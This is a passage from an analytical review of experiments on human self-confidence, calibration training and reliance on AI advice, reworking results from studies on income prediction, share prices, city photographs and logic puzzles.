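An experiment that improves people's self-assessment can test its effect on reliance more directly than a correlation can. Ma and colleagues first needed a way to improve self-assessment. In their second study, 241 people judged profiles without AI. They started with ten practice profiles, on which the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or ECE. They then judged 20 more, during which a control group of 62 received no training and the rest used one of three training methods.

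Before rating their confidence, the 57 people in "Think the opposite" had to name features of the profile that might favour the other answer and give the most likely reason their prediction could be wrong. Someone who predicted a high income for a 50-year-old manager might notice that the manager works only 20 hours a week. The method aims to counter people's habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe.

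"Thinking in bets" gave each of its 67 participants 200 coins. Before rating their confidence, they could bet up to ten coins that their answer was right, and they won or lost the number they bet. At the end they could exchange the coins for money at 200 to the dollar. They did not see their balance during the task because it would have revealed the correct answers.

"Calibration status feedback" (55 people) added a practice session of 20 profiles before the main task. After each profile, participants saw the correct answer and one of three labels, "match", "over-confident" or "under-confident". At the end of the session, they saw how often they had received each label, their average confidence next to their accuracy, and a chart of their accuracy at five levels of confidence beside an ideal chart. They then did the main task without feedback.

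| Method | Accuracy compared with control | ECE compared with control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Higher | Lower | More mental effort |
| Betting | Higher | No significant difference | Hard to use in serious decisions |
| Calibration feedback | Higher | Lower | Extra session, and a need for cases with known answers |

Participants who had to think the opposite found the task more demanding and more complex than the other groups did, and they tended to like it less. Ma and colleagues consider thinking the opposite unsuitable for quick decisions. Betting and feedback did not make the experience worse than it was for the control group.

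The control group had the worst ECE, but its members rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than people in the "think the opposite" and feedback groups rated theirs. This suggests that people's own ratings are a poor measure of their calibration.

Ma and colleagues suspect that betting failed to lower the ECE because losing coins did not matter enough to participants. The largest possible bet was worth five cents. But the rules have a more basic problem, because a bet at even odds is profitable on average whenever the chance of winning is above one half. Someone who is 60% sure gains two coins on average by betting ten and only 0.6 by betting three. To collect the most coins on average, this person and someone who is 95% sure should both bet ten every time, even if the coins were worth more.

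Paying people by Brier score would do better in theory, since they earn most by reporting the probability they actually believe. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports that such scoring rules have not improved calibration in practice.

The feedback labels could also mislead people. Well-calibrated people get most of their unsure answers right, so they see "under-confident" after most of those answers and may conclude that they should be more confident. The final summary should correct this impression, because it compares average confidence with accuracy.

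It is also unclear how much better people became at judging their own accuracy. All three methods raised accuracy, which the researchers attribute to more careful thinking. When overconfident people become more accurate, their ECE usually falls even if they feel as sure as before. For example, if average confidence stays at 80%, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% closes a third of the gap between the two. The feedback group had also practised on 20 extra profiles with the correct answers, so its members may have become better at guessing incomes. However, higher accuracy may not fully explain the changes in ECE, since betting raised accuracy without significantly lowering the ECE.

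Seeing the correct answers does not seem to be enough to fix overconfidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells, and learned the correct answer after each of the first 100 images. On those 100 images, they were right about 70% of the time, yet they were at least 90% certain of almost half their judgements. If feedback did improve self-assessment in the income task, the comparison between confidence and accuracy may have mattered more than the correct answers.

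### Trained people with an AI adviser

For the third study, Ma and colleagues chose the feedback method, which had lowered the ECE without making the task unpleasant. Of 117 participants, 57 went through the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then judged 20 profiles and, after each initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence.

The trained group again had a significantly lower ECE. Neither how often its members switched when they disagreed with the AI (27%) nor how often they agreed with it overall differed significantly from the untrained group. But when they disagreed with the AI, their final answer more often matched that of whichever was more confident, the person or the AI.

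| Measure | Trained group compared with untrained group |
|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | Higher |
| Final accuracy | Higher |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference |
| Accuracy on initial disagreements | No significant difference |
| Errors when the AI was matched | Fewer |
| Errors when the AI was mismatched | More |

The untrained group did not outperform the AI's 75% accuracy before or after seeing its advice. The trained group's final accuracy was above 75%, which Ma and colleagues see as a sign that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone. But trained participants had already averaged 78% before seeing any advice, and the advice did not significantly raise their accuracy.

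Following the more confident party produces both fewer errors when the AI was matched and more when it was mismatched. Suppose a person is right on 70% of profiles and always 70% sure. As in the experiment, the AI makes ten suggestions at 90% confidence, nine of them right, and ten at 60%, six of them right. When the two disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer if it displays 90% and keeps the initial answer if it displays 60%.

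A matched AI is right at 90% and wrong at 60%, so both choices lead to the correct answer. A mismatched AI is wrong at 90% and right at 60%, so both choices lead to the wrong one. The table compares this person with someone equally accurate who tosses a coin in every disagreement, assuming that their accuracy is the same on every profile:

| AI's suggestion | Profiles | Average number of disagreements | Errors when following the more confident party | Errors when tossing a coin |
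|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 13 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Mismatched | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 4 |

The rule doubles the errors on mismatched suggestions but removes all errors on matched ones, for a net gain of 1.5 correct answers in 20. Real participants were less consistent, but training moved them towards the rule. Their extra errors therefore came from a habit that was generally good.

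Ma and colleagues make much the same defence, but only for a well-calibrated AI. If the AI is badly calibrated, the same training could do more harm than good, so they advise designers to check the AI's calibration before training users. People would need other information to make fewer errors on mismatched suggestions, and the researchers suggest teaching them the kinds of cases in which the AI tends to fail.

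### Where the extra accuracy came from

Ma and colleagues give three reasons for the trained group's higher final accuracy: better initial answers, better-calibrated self-confidence, and more sensible choices when participants disagreed with the AI. The results clearly support the first reason, but the evidence that the group used advice better is weaker. The most direct test is accuracy on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and the trained group was not significantly better on those.

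The trained group's lower under-reliance could reflect better income guesses rather than better use of advice. Ann's under-reliance was half of Ben's although they used advice in the same way, so training that only made Ben as good as Ann at guessing incomes would halve his under-reliance. It would also reduce his over-reliance from 58% to 44%, whereas the trained group's over-reliance did not fall significantly, possibly because each participant received only five wrong suggestions and 15 correct ones, which makes over-reliance the noisier score.

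Ma and colleagues offer three explanations for the limited improvement. First, the training may have been too weak, since it did not significantly reduce the share of sure answers that were wrong or unsure answers that were right. Second, the training caused extra errors when the AI was mismatched. Third, self-confidence is only one of many influences on reliance.

The extra errors on mismatched suggestions may help explain why accuracy on disagreements did not rise significantly, but they hardly explain the result for over-reliance. Only one of the AI's five wrong suggestions had high confidence. People who were fairly sure of their own answer, and who chose between it and the AI's by confidence, would have rejected the other four. Better use of confidence should therefore have reduced over-reliance.

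Training may still have improved the use of advice. If trained participants made errors unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on only about seven profiles each, which is very few for measuring anyone's accuracy. The researchers also planned for a sample of 90, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between two groups, so they could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

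They also argue that participants who were right 78% of the time had little to gain from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The possible gain depends on which profiles participants found hard. If they were equally accurate on the ten profiles where the AI's confidence was high and on the other ten, they could have reached 84% by following the AI on the first ten and their own judgment on the rest. But participants and the AI probably found many of the same profiles hard. If participants were right on 88% of the AI's high-confidence profiles and 68% of the others, the same strategy would have raised their accuracy only to 79%.

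*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarizes these experiments as showing that calibrating self-confidence can make reliance more appropriate but is not enough on its own. It lists considering counterfactuals and thinking in bets as examples of calibration methods. But feedback was the only method Ma and colleagues tested with an AI, so their results don't show whether the other two would change how people use advice.

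Any of these methods would also be awkward in many workplaces, because people have to commit to an answer and rate their confidence before they see the AI's suggestion, which takes time. Ma and colleagues hope software could one day estimate confidence from behaviour, such as hesitation. They also think the best method may vary from person to person, since betting might make risk-takers more confident and cautious people less so.

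### The same training without an AI

Cau and Spano used the same task and a close copy of the feedback training, and added a group that continued without an AI. In a preliminary experiment, 128 people judged 20 profiles with feedback after each answer and got 60.6% right. Based on these results, the researchers defined overconfident people as those whose average confidence was more than five percentage points above their accuracy.

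In the main experiment, all 159 participants went through the feedback session and learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They were then split into three groups of 53, and each person judged another 20 profiles. The first group had no AI. People in the second group gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and confidence. The third group had a "personalised" AI, which adapted the timing and form of its help to each person's results in the feedback session. The AI was again right on 15 of the 20 profiles.

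| Group | Accuracy during training | Accuracy afterwards | ECE during training | ECE afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AI after an initial answer | 62.9% | 70.3% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Personalised AI | 60.7% | 67.1% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

(The paper's statistical comparison gives a slightly smaller gap in ECE between the first two groups after training, 0.08 instead of 0.10.)

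People without an AI did not improve after the training. Of the 53 in that group, 42 were overconfident during the feedback session and 44 were overconfident afterwards, although most of them had just learned that they were overconfident. Cau and Spano conclude that feedback alone was not enough to improve either accuracy or calibration.

This does not directly contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared trained people with untrained ones. Cau and Spano trained everyone, so they could only compare two sets of profiles, and the later set may have been harder for people. Participants also received feedback throughout the first set, so any quick benefit would already have raised the training figures.

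The contrast is still large, since trained people in the earlier experiment got 78% of their initial answers right. The choice of profiles may explain part of the difference. Ma and colleagues tried to reflect the mix of people in the dataset, while Cau and Spano used ten people who earned more than $50,000 and ten who did not. If one answer was correct more often in the earlier experiment, feedback could have taught participants to favor it, which would raise accuracy in that experiment but not in a balanced set.

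People who received the AI's advice after giving an initial answer were more accurate than those without an AI, but their 70.3% accuracy was below the 75% they would have reached by copying every suggestion. Cau and Spano looked more closely at the 49 people in this group who had been classed as overconfident in the training session. These participants had an over-reliance of 86% and an under-reliance of 11% by the formulas Ma and colleagues used. On average, their final answers were wrong on 4.3 of the five profiles where the AI was wrong and about 1.7 of the 15 where it was right. They switched their answer in 59% of disagreements with the AI, more than twice the rate of the trained group in the earlier experiment.

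Their lower ECE is weak evidence that they knew better when they were right. The AI was well calibrated on these profiles, so anyone who copied its answers and its confidence would have had an ECE of about 0.05. In an analysis they had not planned as a main test, Cau and Spano found that people who agreed with the AI more had a lower ECE (correlation −0.536), and they attribute most of the improvement to people adopting the AI's answers and confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, likewise found that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's.

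The ECE again correlated with under-reliance (0.604) but not significantly with over-reliance (−0.169). Copying could explain this pattern too. People who copy a well-calibrated AI have a low ECE and make few errors when the AI is right, but copying doesn't protect them when it is wrong. A correlation with over-reliance would also have been hard to detect, because nearly everyone followed most of the wrong advice.

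The personalised AI worked in much the same way for almost everyone. Forty-six of the 53 people were overconfident, less accurate than the AI but at least as confident. All 46 saw the AI's suggestion immediately when its confidence was high, and only after giving an initial answer when its confidence was low. The personalised group did better than people without an AI, but its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the group that always answered before seeing the AI's suggestion.

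Cau and Spano also compared people with different attitudes to thinking. Those who enjoy mentally demanding tasks gave higher estimates of their own accuracy but were no more accurate than others. Those who said they were willing to consider evidence against their beliefs were more accurate after the training and under-relied on the AI less. However, they also agreed with the AI more often, so part of their advantage may have come from following it.

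In both experiments the feedback stopped before the main task began. Cau and Spano suggest reminding people of their overconfidence while they are deciding, or advising them to lower their stated confidence by a certain amount.

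## How a person's own certainty decides whether advice is taken

Training people to judge their own answers better can improve their use of advice only if self-confidence affects whether they take it. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, made an early and strong version of this claim. In their study of chess positions, people's self-confidence determined whether they accepted the AI's suggestions, while their confidence in the AI did not. When the AI performed badly, people often blamed themselves. They then lost self-confidence and accepted more of its bad suggestions, which Chong and colleagues call a vicious cycle.

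### The threshold model

Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, turn this finding into a simple model. If *C* is the person's self-confidence on a case and τ is a cut-off, then

$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} \text{initial answer} & \text{if } C > \tau \\ \text{AI's suggestion} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A doctor with a cut-off of 75% keeps every diagnosis they are more than 75% sure of and takes the AI's answer on the rest, regardless of how confident the AI is or whether either answer is correct. The doctor can therefore keep a wrong diagnosis they are sure of or give up a correct one they doubt.

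Suppose this doctor disagrees with the AI on 100 scans. The doctor is sure on 60 of them and right on 40 of those, and is unsure on the other 40 and right on 15 of those. The table shows what happens under the model, and what would happen if the same doctor felt sure, or unsure, about everything:

| Doctor's self-confidence | Correct final answers | Incorrect self-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
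|---|---|---|---|
| High on 60 scans, low on 40 | 65 | 20 | 15 |
| High on all 100 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Low on all 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Making the doctor more or less confident in every case removes one kind of error and adds more of the other. The doctor does best in the first row because their sure answers are right more often than their unsure ones.

### Predicting share prices

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the tendency in 2,420 decisions by 121 people in the UK. Each participant read short excerpts about 20 unnamed companies, based on journalists' summaries of calls between managers and analysts. After each excerpt, they predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall over three days.

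Participants answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise). The sign showed their prediction and the distance from zero showed their self-confidence, so −80 meant they were fairly sure of a fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and its stated accuracy, which the researchers randomly assigned as 51% or 80%, and set the slider again.

Takayanagi and colleagues counted self-confidence as high if it was above the median and low otherwise. When the AI contradicted people, they switched to its prediction this often:

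| Disagreements | High self-confidence | Low self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.2% | 42.3% |
| Stated AI accuracy 51% | 16.0% | 39.8% |
| Stated AI accuracy 80% | 29.8% | 44.9% |
| AI was right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| AI was wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

When an AI's prediction conflicted with their own, people who were unsure of their answer accepted it 40% of the time, even when the AI was described as little better than a coin toss. People who were sure accepted only 30% of conflicting predictions from an AI with a stated accuracy of 80%. The stated accuracy had a significant effect only on people who were sure.

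Certainty reduced acceptance of right predictions by 13 percentage points and of wrong ones by 22. Unsure people accepted right and wrong predictions about equally often, while sure people were slightly better at telling them apart. The threshold model is too strict, since a fixed cut-off at the median would have produced acceptance rates of 0% among sure people and 100% among unsure people. Mahmood and colleagues allow for this by letting the cut-off vary between people and over time.

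The slider may also exaggerate the effect. Suppose two people predict a rise, one at 20 and the other at 80, and the AI's contrary prediction moves each of them 40 points. The first ends at −20, which counts as accepting the advice, while the second ends at 40, which counts as rejecting it, even though both moved equally far.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, avoid this problem by counting any movement of at least 3.5% of the slider's width as a change. In their main experiments, 436 people in the United States judged paintings, city photographs, online comments or incomes. The odds that people moved the slider after seeing advice were 44% lower for each additional standard deviation of initial confidence.

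The results were much the same among 37 dermatologists who decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with odds 41% lower. More experienced dermatologists were also less likely to respond to advice, even at the same level of confidence. Part of the effect could come from the scale, because people who start at the end of the slider can't move further when the advice agrees with them.

The puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* recorded answers and confidence separately. Participants picked the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the AI contradicted them, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. The sample was small and the analysis was unplanned, but the result is in the same direction as in the larger experiments, and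 here the slider can't explain it. The AI was wrong in nearly half of these disagreements, so rejecting its answer was often the right choice.

### What "nearly 50%" measures

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that "self-confidence shaping", deliberately moving someone's self-confidence to a chosen level, could improve the joint performance of a person and an AI by nearly 50%. They get this figure by comparing how often sure and unsure people accepted the AI's predictions. When the AI was right, unsure people accepted its prediction 41.2% of the time, about 48% more often than sure people (27.9%). When it was wrong, sure people accepted its prediction 20.9% of the time, about 52% less often than unsure people (43.2%).

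These are changes in how often people accept advice that contradicts them. The change in how often they end up right is much smaller. The published rates imply that in every 100 disagreements, people were sure in about 55 and unsure in 45, and that the AI was right in about 18 of the 55 and 20 of the 45. From these numbers we can estimate how many final answers would be correct:

| Scenario | Correct final answers per 100 disagreements |
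|---|---|
| As observed | 57 |
| People always keep their initial answer | 62 |
| Self-confidence is low whenever the AI is right and high whenever it is wrong | 65 |

Perfect control of self-confidence would thus add about eight correct answers per 100 disagreements, only three more than ignoring the AI would add. The gain across all decisions would be smaller, because in this calculation answers stay the same when the person and the AI agree.

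Perfect control of people's self-confidence would also require knowing whether the AI is right in each case, and anyone who knew that could tell people the answer. A designer without this knowledge could only raise or lower self-confidence across a whole class of cases. At the observed rates, making confident people unsure gains 13 correct answers per 100 disagreements where the AI is right and loses 22 per 100 where it is wrong. This increases the total number of correct answers only if the AI is right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

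Takayanagi and colleagues describe a more realistic use. In a market crisis, an AI's accuracy might fall to 55% while experienced investors still get 65% right but lose faith in their own judgement. If the AI's and the investors' errors are independent, the AI would be right in about 40% of disagreements. If the investors took its advice at the rates seen in the experiment, restoring their self-confidence would raise their accuracy on disagreements from 51% to 59%, though they would get 60% by always keeping their own answer.

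The calculation assumes that people whose self-confidence has changed would treat advice the way naturally confident or unconfident people do, which the experiment didn't test. Confident participants may have known more about markets or read clearer excerpts, and boosting someone's self-confidence would give them neither advantage.

The researchers found that the tone of a text might influence self-confidence. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each excerpt with the same facts, and people were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than the neutral one. However, the correlation between the strength of the tone and self-confidence was only 0.22. A more positive text might also make people more likely to predict a rise, whatever the facts. To decide when to step in, a system would first have to detect whether someone is sure. Simple statistical models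 could predict this from the person's traits and the text with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### People who overrate their performance

Self-confidence can also mean how well people think they are doing overall. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate their performance. In the study, 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions with four options each. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

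He and colleagues compared people who underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their score on the first set. They also used the RAIR and RSR measures, which show how often people correct a wrong answer when the AI is right and how often they keep a right one when it is wrong:

| First set of questions | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
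| Switched when the AI disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| RSR | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often and missed more of its correct suggestions, which He and colleagues describe as under-reliance. This fits the idea that certainty makes people resist advice. But certainty should also have helped them keep their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, and they scored low on the measure of this, relative self-reliance (RSR).

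The way the groups were formed could explain this. If two people each expect to get four of the six questions right, the one who gets three counts as an overestimator and the one who gets five counts as an underestimator. Every correct suggestion people reject and every correct answer they give up lowers their score, which makes them more likely to count as overestimators. RAIR and RSR would therefore be lower in that group even if overestimation had no effect on how people use advice. The estimates also covered final answers given with the AI's help, so they do not directly measure how sure people were beforehand.

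Between the two sets, about half of the participants went through a tutorial of four questions. It gave them the correct answers and, when they were wrong, explained why. He and colleagues then looked at the 37 underestimators and 50 overestimators who had received it:

| | Underestimators before | Underestimators after | Overestimators before | Overestimators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
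| Switched when the AI disagreed | 47% | 48% | 31% | 36% |
| RAIR | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| RSR | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

The underestimators got significantly worse on every measure except switching, which hardly changed. The overestimators improved, but not significantly once the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made underestimators feel superior to the AI, or made them less willing to rely on it by showing them its mistakes. We would expect either effect to make them switch less often, but they didn't.

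Luck is a simpler explanation. People who scored higher than they expected on six questions were probably lucky on some of them, and those who scored lower were probably unlucky. On a new set of questions, both groups' scores should move back towards the average of all participants, which was 57% over the two sets, and they did. The average gap between estimated and actual scores also fell, from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. Luck could explain part of this improvement in self-assessment too, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

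Comparing these people with similar ones who had no tutorial would help separate the tutorial's effect from luck. He and colleagues did compare everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't on the second set, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. They think its benefits for overestimators and its harm to underestimators cancelled out, but the result is equally consistent with the tutorial having little effect on anyone's use of advice.

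### Self-confidence and confidence in the AI

Later work suggests that people's confidence in the AI matters as well as their self-confidence. In a study of truss design summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, higher confidence in the AI made designers more likely to accept its suggestions, and higher self-confidence made them less likely to. Their self-confidence also fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even if the AI had got better.

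*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) covers a related choice, whether to hand a whole task over to an AI. People with higher self-confidence delegated less, but beliefs about the AI's accuracy had a larger effect. Self-confidence made no significant difference before the first trial, when people had no experience of the task.

Self-confidence can also affect whether people ask for advice at all. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask for a plan written by a language model. They were more likely to ask when they had low confidence in themselves and high confidence in the AI. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI-written plan, and people who used the plans often didn't notice. People who are unsure of themselves may therefore be the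 most likely to ask for help and poorly equipped to check it.

### Fitting the AI to people's certainty

Mahmood and colleagues propose changing the AI instead of the person. If people only take advice when they are unsure, the AI should be most accurate on the cases that make them unsure. Their method therefore gives more weight in training to examples on which people have low self-confidence, instead of weighting every example equally as ordinary training does.

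Under the threshold model, if the designer knows the cut-off, the best weight is 1 for cases below it and 0 for cases above it. If the cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best weight is 1 − *C*, so a case on which people are 60% sure has a weight of 0.4 and one on which they are 90% sure has a weight of 0.1.

In experiments, participants were significantly more accurate with an AI trained this way than with a standard one, mainly on cases where they were less confident. In simulations, the method's advantage over an AI trained to focus on people's weak areas was greatest when people's confidence was badly calibrated. This makes sense because an AI that is excellent on the cases people get wrong is little use if they feel sure of their answers.

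The method can't help people who are sure and wrong. Mahmood and colleagues classify their mistakes as "uncontrollable human loss" because, in the model, no suggestion would change these people's minds. In the share-price experiment, however, participants who felt sure still accepted 28% of the right predictions that contradicted them and 21% of the wrong ones. An AI that neglected all the cases where people feel sure would therefore correct fewer of their mistakes and could persuade them to abandon right answers.

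## AI that sounds too sure or not sure enough

The AI in the income-prediction studies was well calibrated, but many real systems display more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and some display less. Two experiments tested how people respond to badly calibrated confidence, using different definitions of it. In an experiment with city photographs, the AI's average confidence was higher or lower than its accuracy. In an experiment with logic puzzles, suggestions counted as badly calibrated if they were wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

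### City photographs

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. People without help averaged 65.1% correct on these photographs. The AI was scripted to be right on 70% of them for every participant, but its average confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

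Participants judged ten photographs to get used to the AI, answered questions about how much they trusted it, and then judged 30 more. They never learned the correct answers.

| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Well-calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Misuse rate | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse rate | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

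Li and colleagues define the misuse rate as the percentage of tasks in which someone switched to a wrong AI suggestion, and the disuse rate as the percentage in which someone did not switch to a correct one. Compared with the well-calibrated AI, the overconfident AI significantly raised misuse and the underconfident AI significantly raised disuse. Both significantly reduced the gain in accuracy.

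The published figures are consistent only if the 73% disuse rate includes photographs that people had already got right, where they had no reason to change their answers. The rate therefore doesn't mean that people rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct advice. The misuse rate seems to be a share of the suggestions that each person adopted, not of all the wrong suggestions.

If we assume that people changed an answer only to adopt the AI's, we can use the disuse rates and accuracy gains to calculate how many wrong answers they corrected and how many correct ones they gave up. With the well-calibrated AI, the average person corrected 5.7 wrong answers in 30 photographs and gave up 2.1 correct ones. With the overconfident AI, people corrected almost as many, 5.6, but gave up 3.5 correct ones. With the underconfident AI, they corrected only 3.5 and gave up 1.5 correct ones.

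The extra ten points of AI confidence led people to abandon correct answers without helping them correct more wrong ones. People's self-confidence may explain why. Those whose initial answer was wrong were probably less sure of it on average, so AI confidence of 70% was often enough to make them switch. Those who still resisted at 70% would then be mostly people who were sure and right. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not record self-confidence for each photograph.

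The advice helped less when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, but it still helped. If participants started at about 65% accuracy, like people without help, they finished at roughly 77% with the well-calibrated AI and 72% with the two miscalibrated AIs. All three groups would then have been more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 70% of the time.

Most people with an underconfident or overconfident AI thought its confidence was appropriate. When asked whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

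Li and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had little evidence of how accurate the AI was. They had seen ten photographs and no correct answers, so they could compare the AI only with their own guesses. Even the correct answers would not have helped much, because a gap of ten points is too small to detect reliably in ten photographs. An AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right in about 32% of cases, and one that is right 60% of the time gets seven or more right in about 38% of cases.

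### Warning people about the AI's confidence

A second experiment with another 126 people tested whether a warning would help. Before the ten practice photographs, a notice told participants whether their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and explained the term with an example. They had to spend at least ten seconds on the notice and confirm that they had understood it. During practice they also learned whether each of their final answers was right, and afterwards they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. They again received no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

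This time, 76.2% of people with the underconfident AI and 73.8% of those with the overconfident one described it correctly. Their decisions hardly improved:

| AI | Warning | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Underconfident | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Well calibrated | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Well calibrated | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
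| Overconfident | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Overconfident | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

(These are averages per person in 30 photographs, worked out as before, so rounding affects some of the net gains. "Yes" for the well-calibrated AI means a notice that it was well calibrated.)

People who knew that the AI was overconfident gave up half as many correct answers as people who didn't know, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones, so they gained almost nothing overall. They were more reluctant to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and their adoption rate was 46.1%, compared with 69.6% for people who didn't know. Their misuse rate was lower (31.6% versus 41.3%), but their disuse rate was higher (80.4% versus 73.2%).

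Ideally, people who received the warning would have adjusted the displayed confidence themselves. An AI that displays 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time is still slightly more accurate than someone who is right 65% of the time. Instead, they trusted the AI's predictions less, as well as its stated confidence. They rated their trust in the predictions at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 among people who had received no warning, although the AI was equally accurate in both experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would judge a coworker, and may take overconfidence for arrogance and a lack of confidence for a lack of skill.

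A general loss of trust explains the results of both notices better than a misleading example does, though the wording of the notice about the overconfident AI could have made things worse. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a stated confidence of 80% would have expected the AI to be right 60% of the time, less often than people could be on their own. The notice about the underconfident AI described an equally large gap in the other direction, which should have made people adopt more of its advice, but their adoption rate rose only from 40.5% to 44.9%, which was not a significant change.

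The warned groups also received feedback during practice, so the notice was not the only difference between the experiments. But people with the well-calibrated AI received the same feedback and barely changed their behaviour, so learning of the miscalibration probably caused the change in the warned groups. Li and colleagues still think users should know when an AI's confidence is unreliable, but they want designers to explain that poor confidence scores don't imply poor predictions. A notice telling people how many points to add or subtract might do this better than the word "overconfident", but the experiment did not include one.

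### Logic puzzles

In the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, all 184 participants worked with the same simulated AI. For each of 20 puzzles, they chose one of five answers, saw the AI's suggestion with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot test had solved only about 26% of them alone. After the advice, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight matched puzzles and by two points on the seven mismatched ones.

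The large difference is between two sets of puzzles answered by the same AI, not between a well-calibrated AI and a badly calibrated one. Anyone who follows the AI's confidence will choose well on matched puzzles and badly on mismatched ones, so the result shows that people paid attention to the confidence labels. It can't show how much they would gain from a better-calibrated AI, which would also produce some mismatches.

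The gap would mean even less if the AI had given more correct answers on the matched puzzles. The paper does not report how many suggestions in each group were correct, but we can work out how the groups compare from people's ratings of the advice. On a four-point scale of usefulness, matched suggestions averaged 2.21 and mismatched ones 2.09. When the same 15 suggestions are grouped by confidence, those with high confidence averaged 2.48 and those with low confidence 1.87. Both groupings must give the same total rating, which is possible only if seven suggestions had high confidence and eight had low.

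The seven high-confidence suggestions are the correct ones in the matched group and the wrong ones in the mismatched group. The mismatched group also has seven suggestions, made up of those same wrong ones and the correct ones given with low confidence. Both groups must therefore contain the same number of correct suggestions. Because the matched group has eight puzzles and the mismatched group has seven, correct suggestions make up a smaller share of the matched group. A higher share of correct advice therefore can't explain the larger gain on matched puzzles.

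By the same numbers, the labels were almost useless. Since the AI was right on ten puzzles in all, each group must have had three, four or five correct suggestions. If the number was four, the AI was right in four of seven cases (57%) when its confidence was high and four of eight (50%) when it was low. People who ignored the labels and copied every suggestion would have solved half the puzzles, about twice as many as people solved alone in the pilot test.

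Fregosi and colleagues also measured two biases. For automation bias, they took cases where the initial answer was right and the AI was wrong, and divided the odds that people gave up their answer by the odds that they kept it. For conservatism bias, they took cases where the initial answer was wrong and the AI was right, and divided the odds that people rejected the suggestion by the odds that they accepted it.

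| AI suggestions | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Mismatched | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

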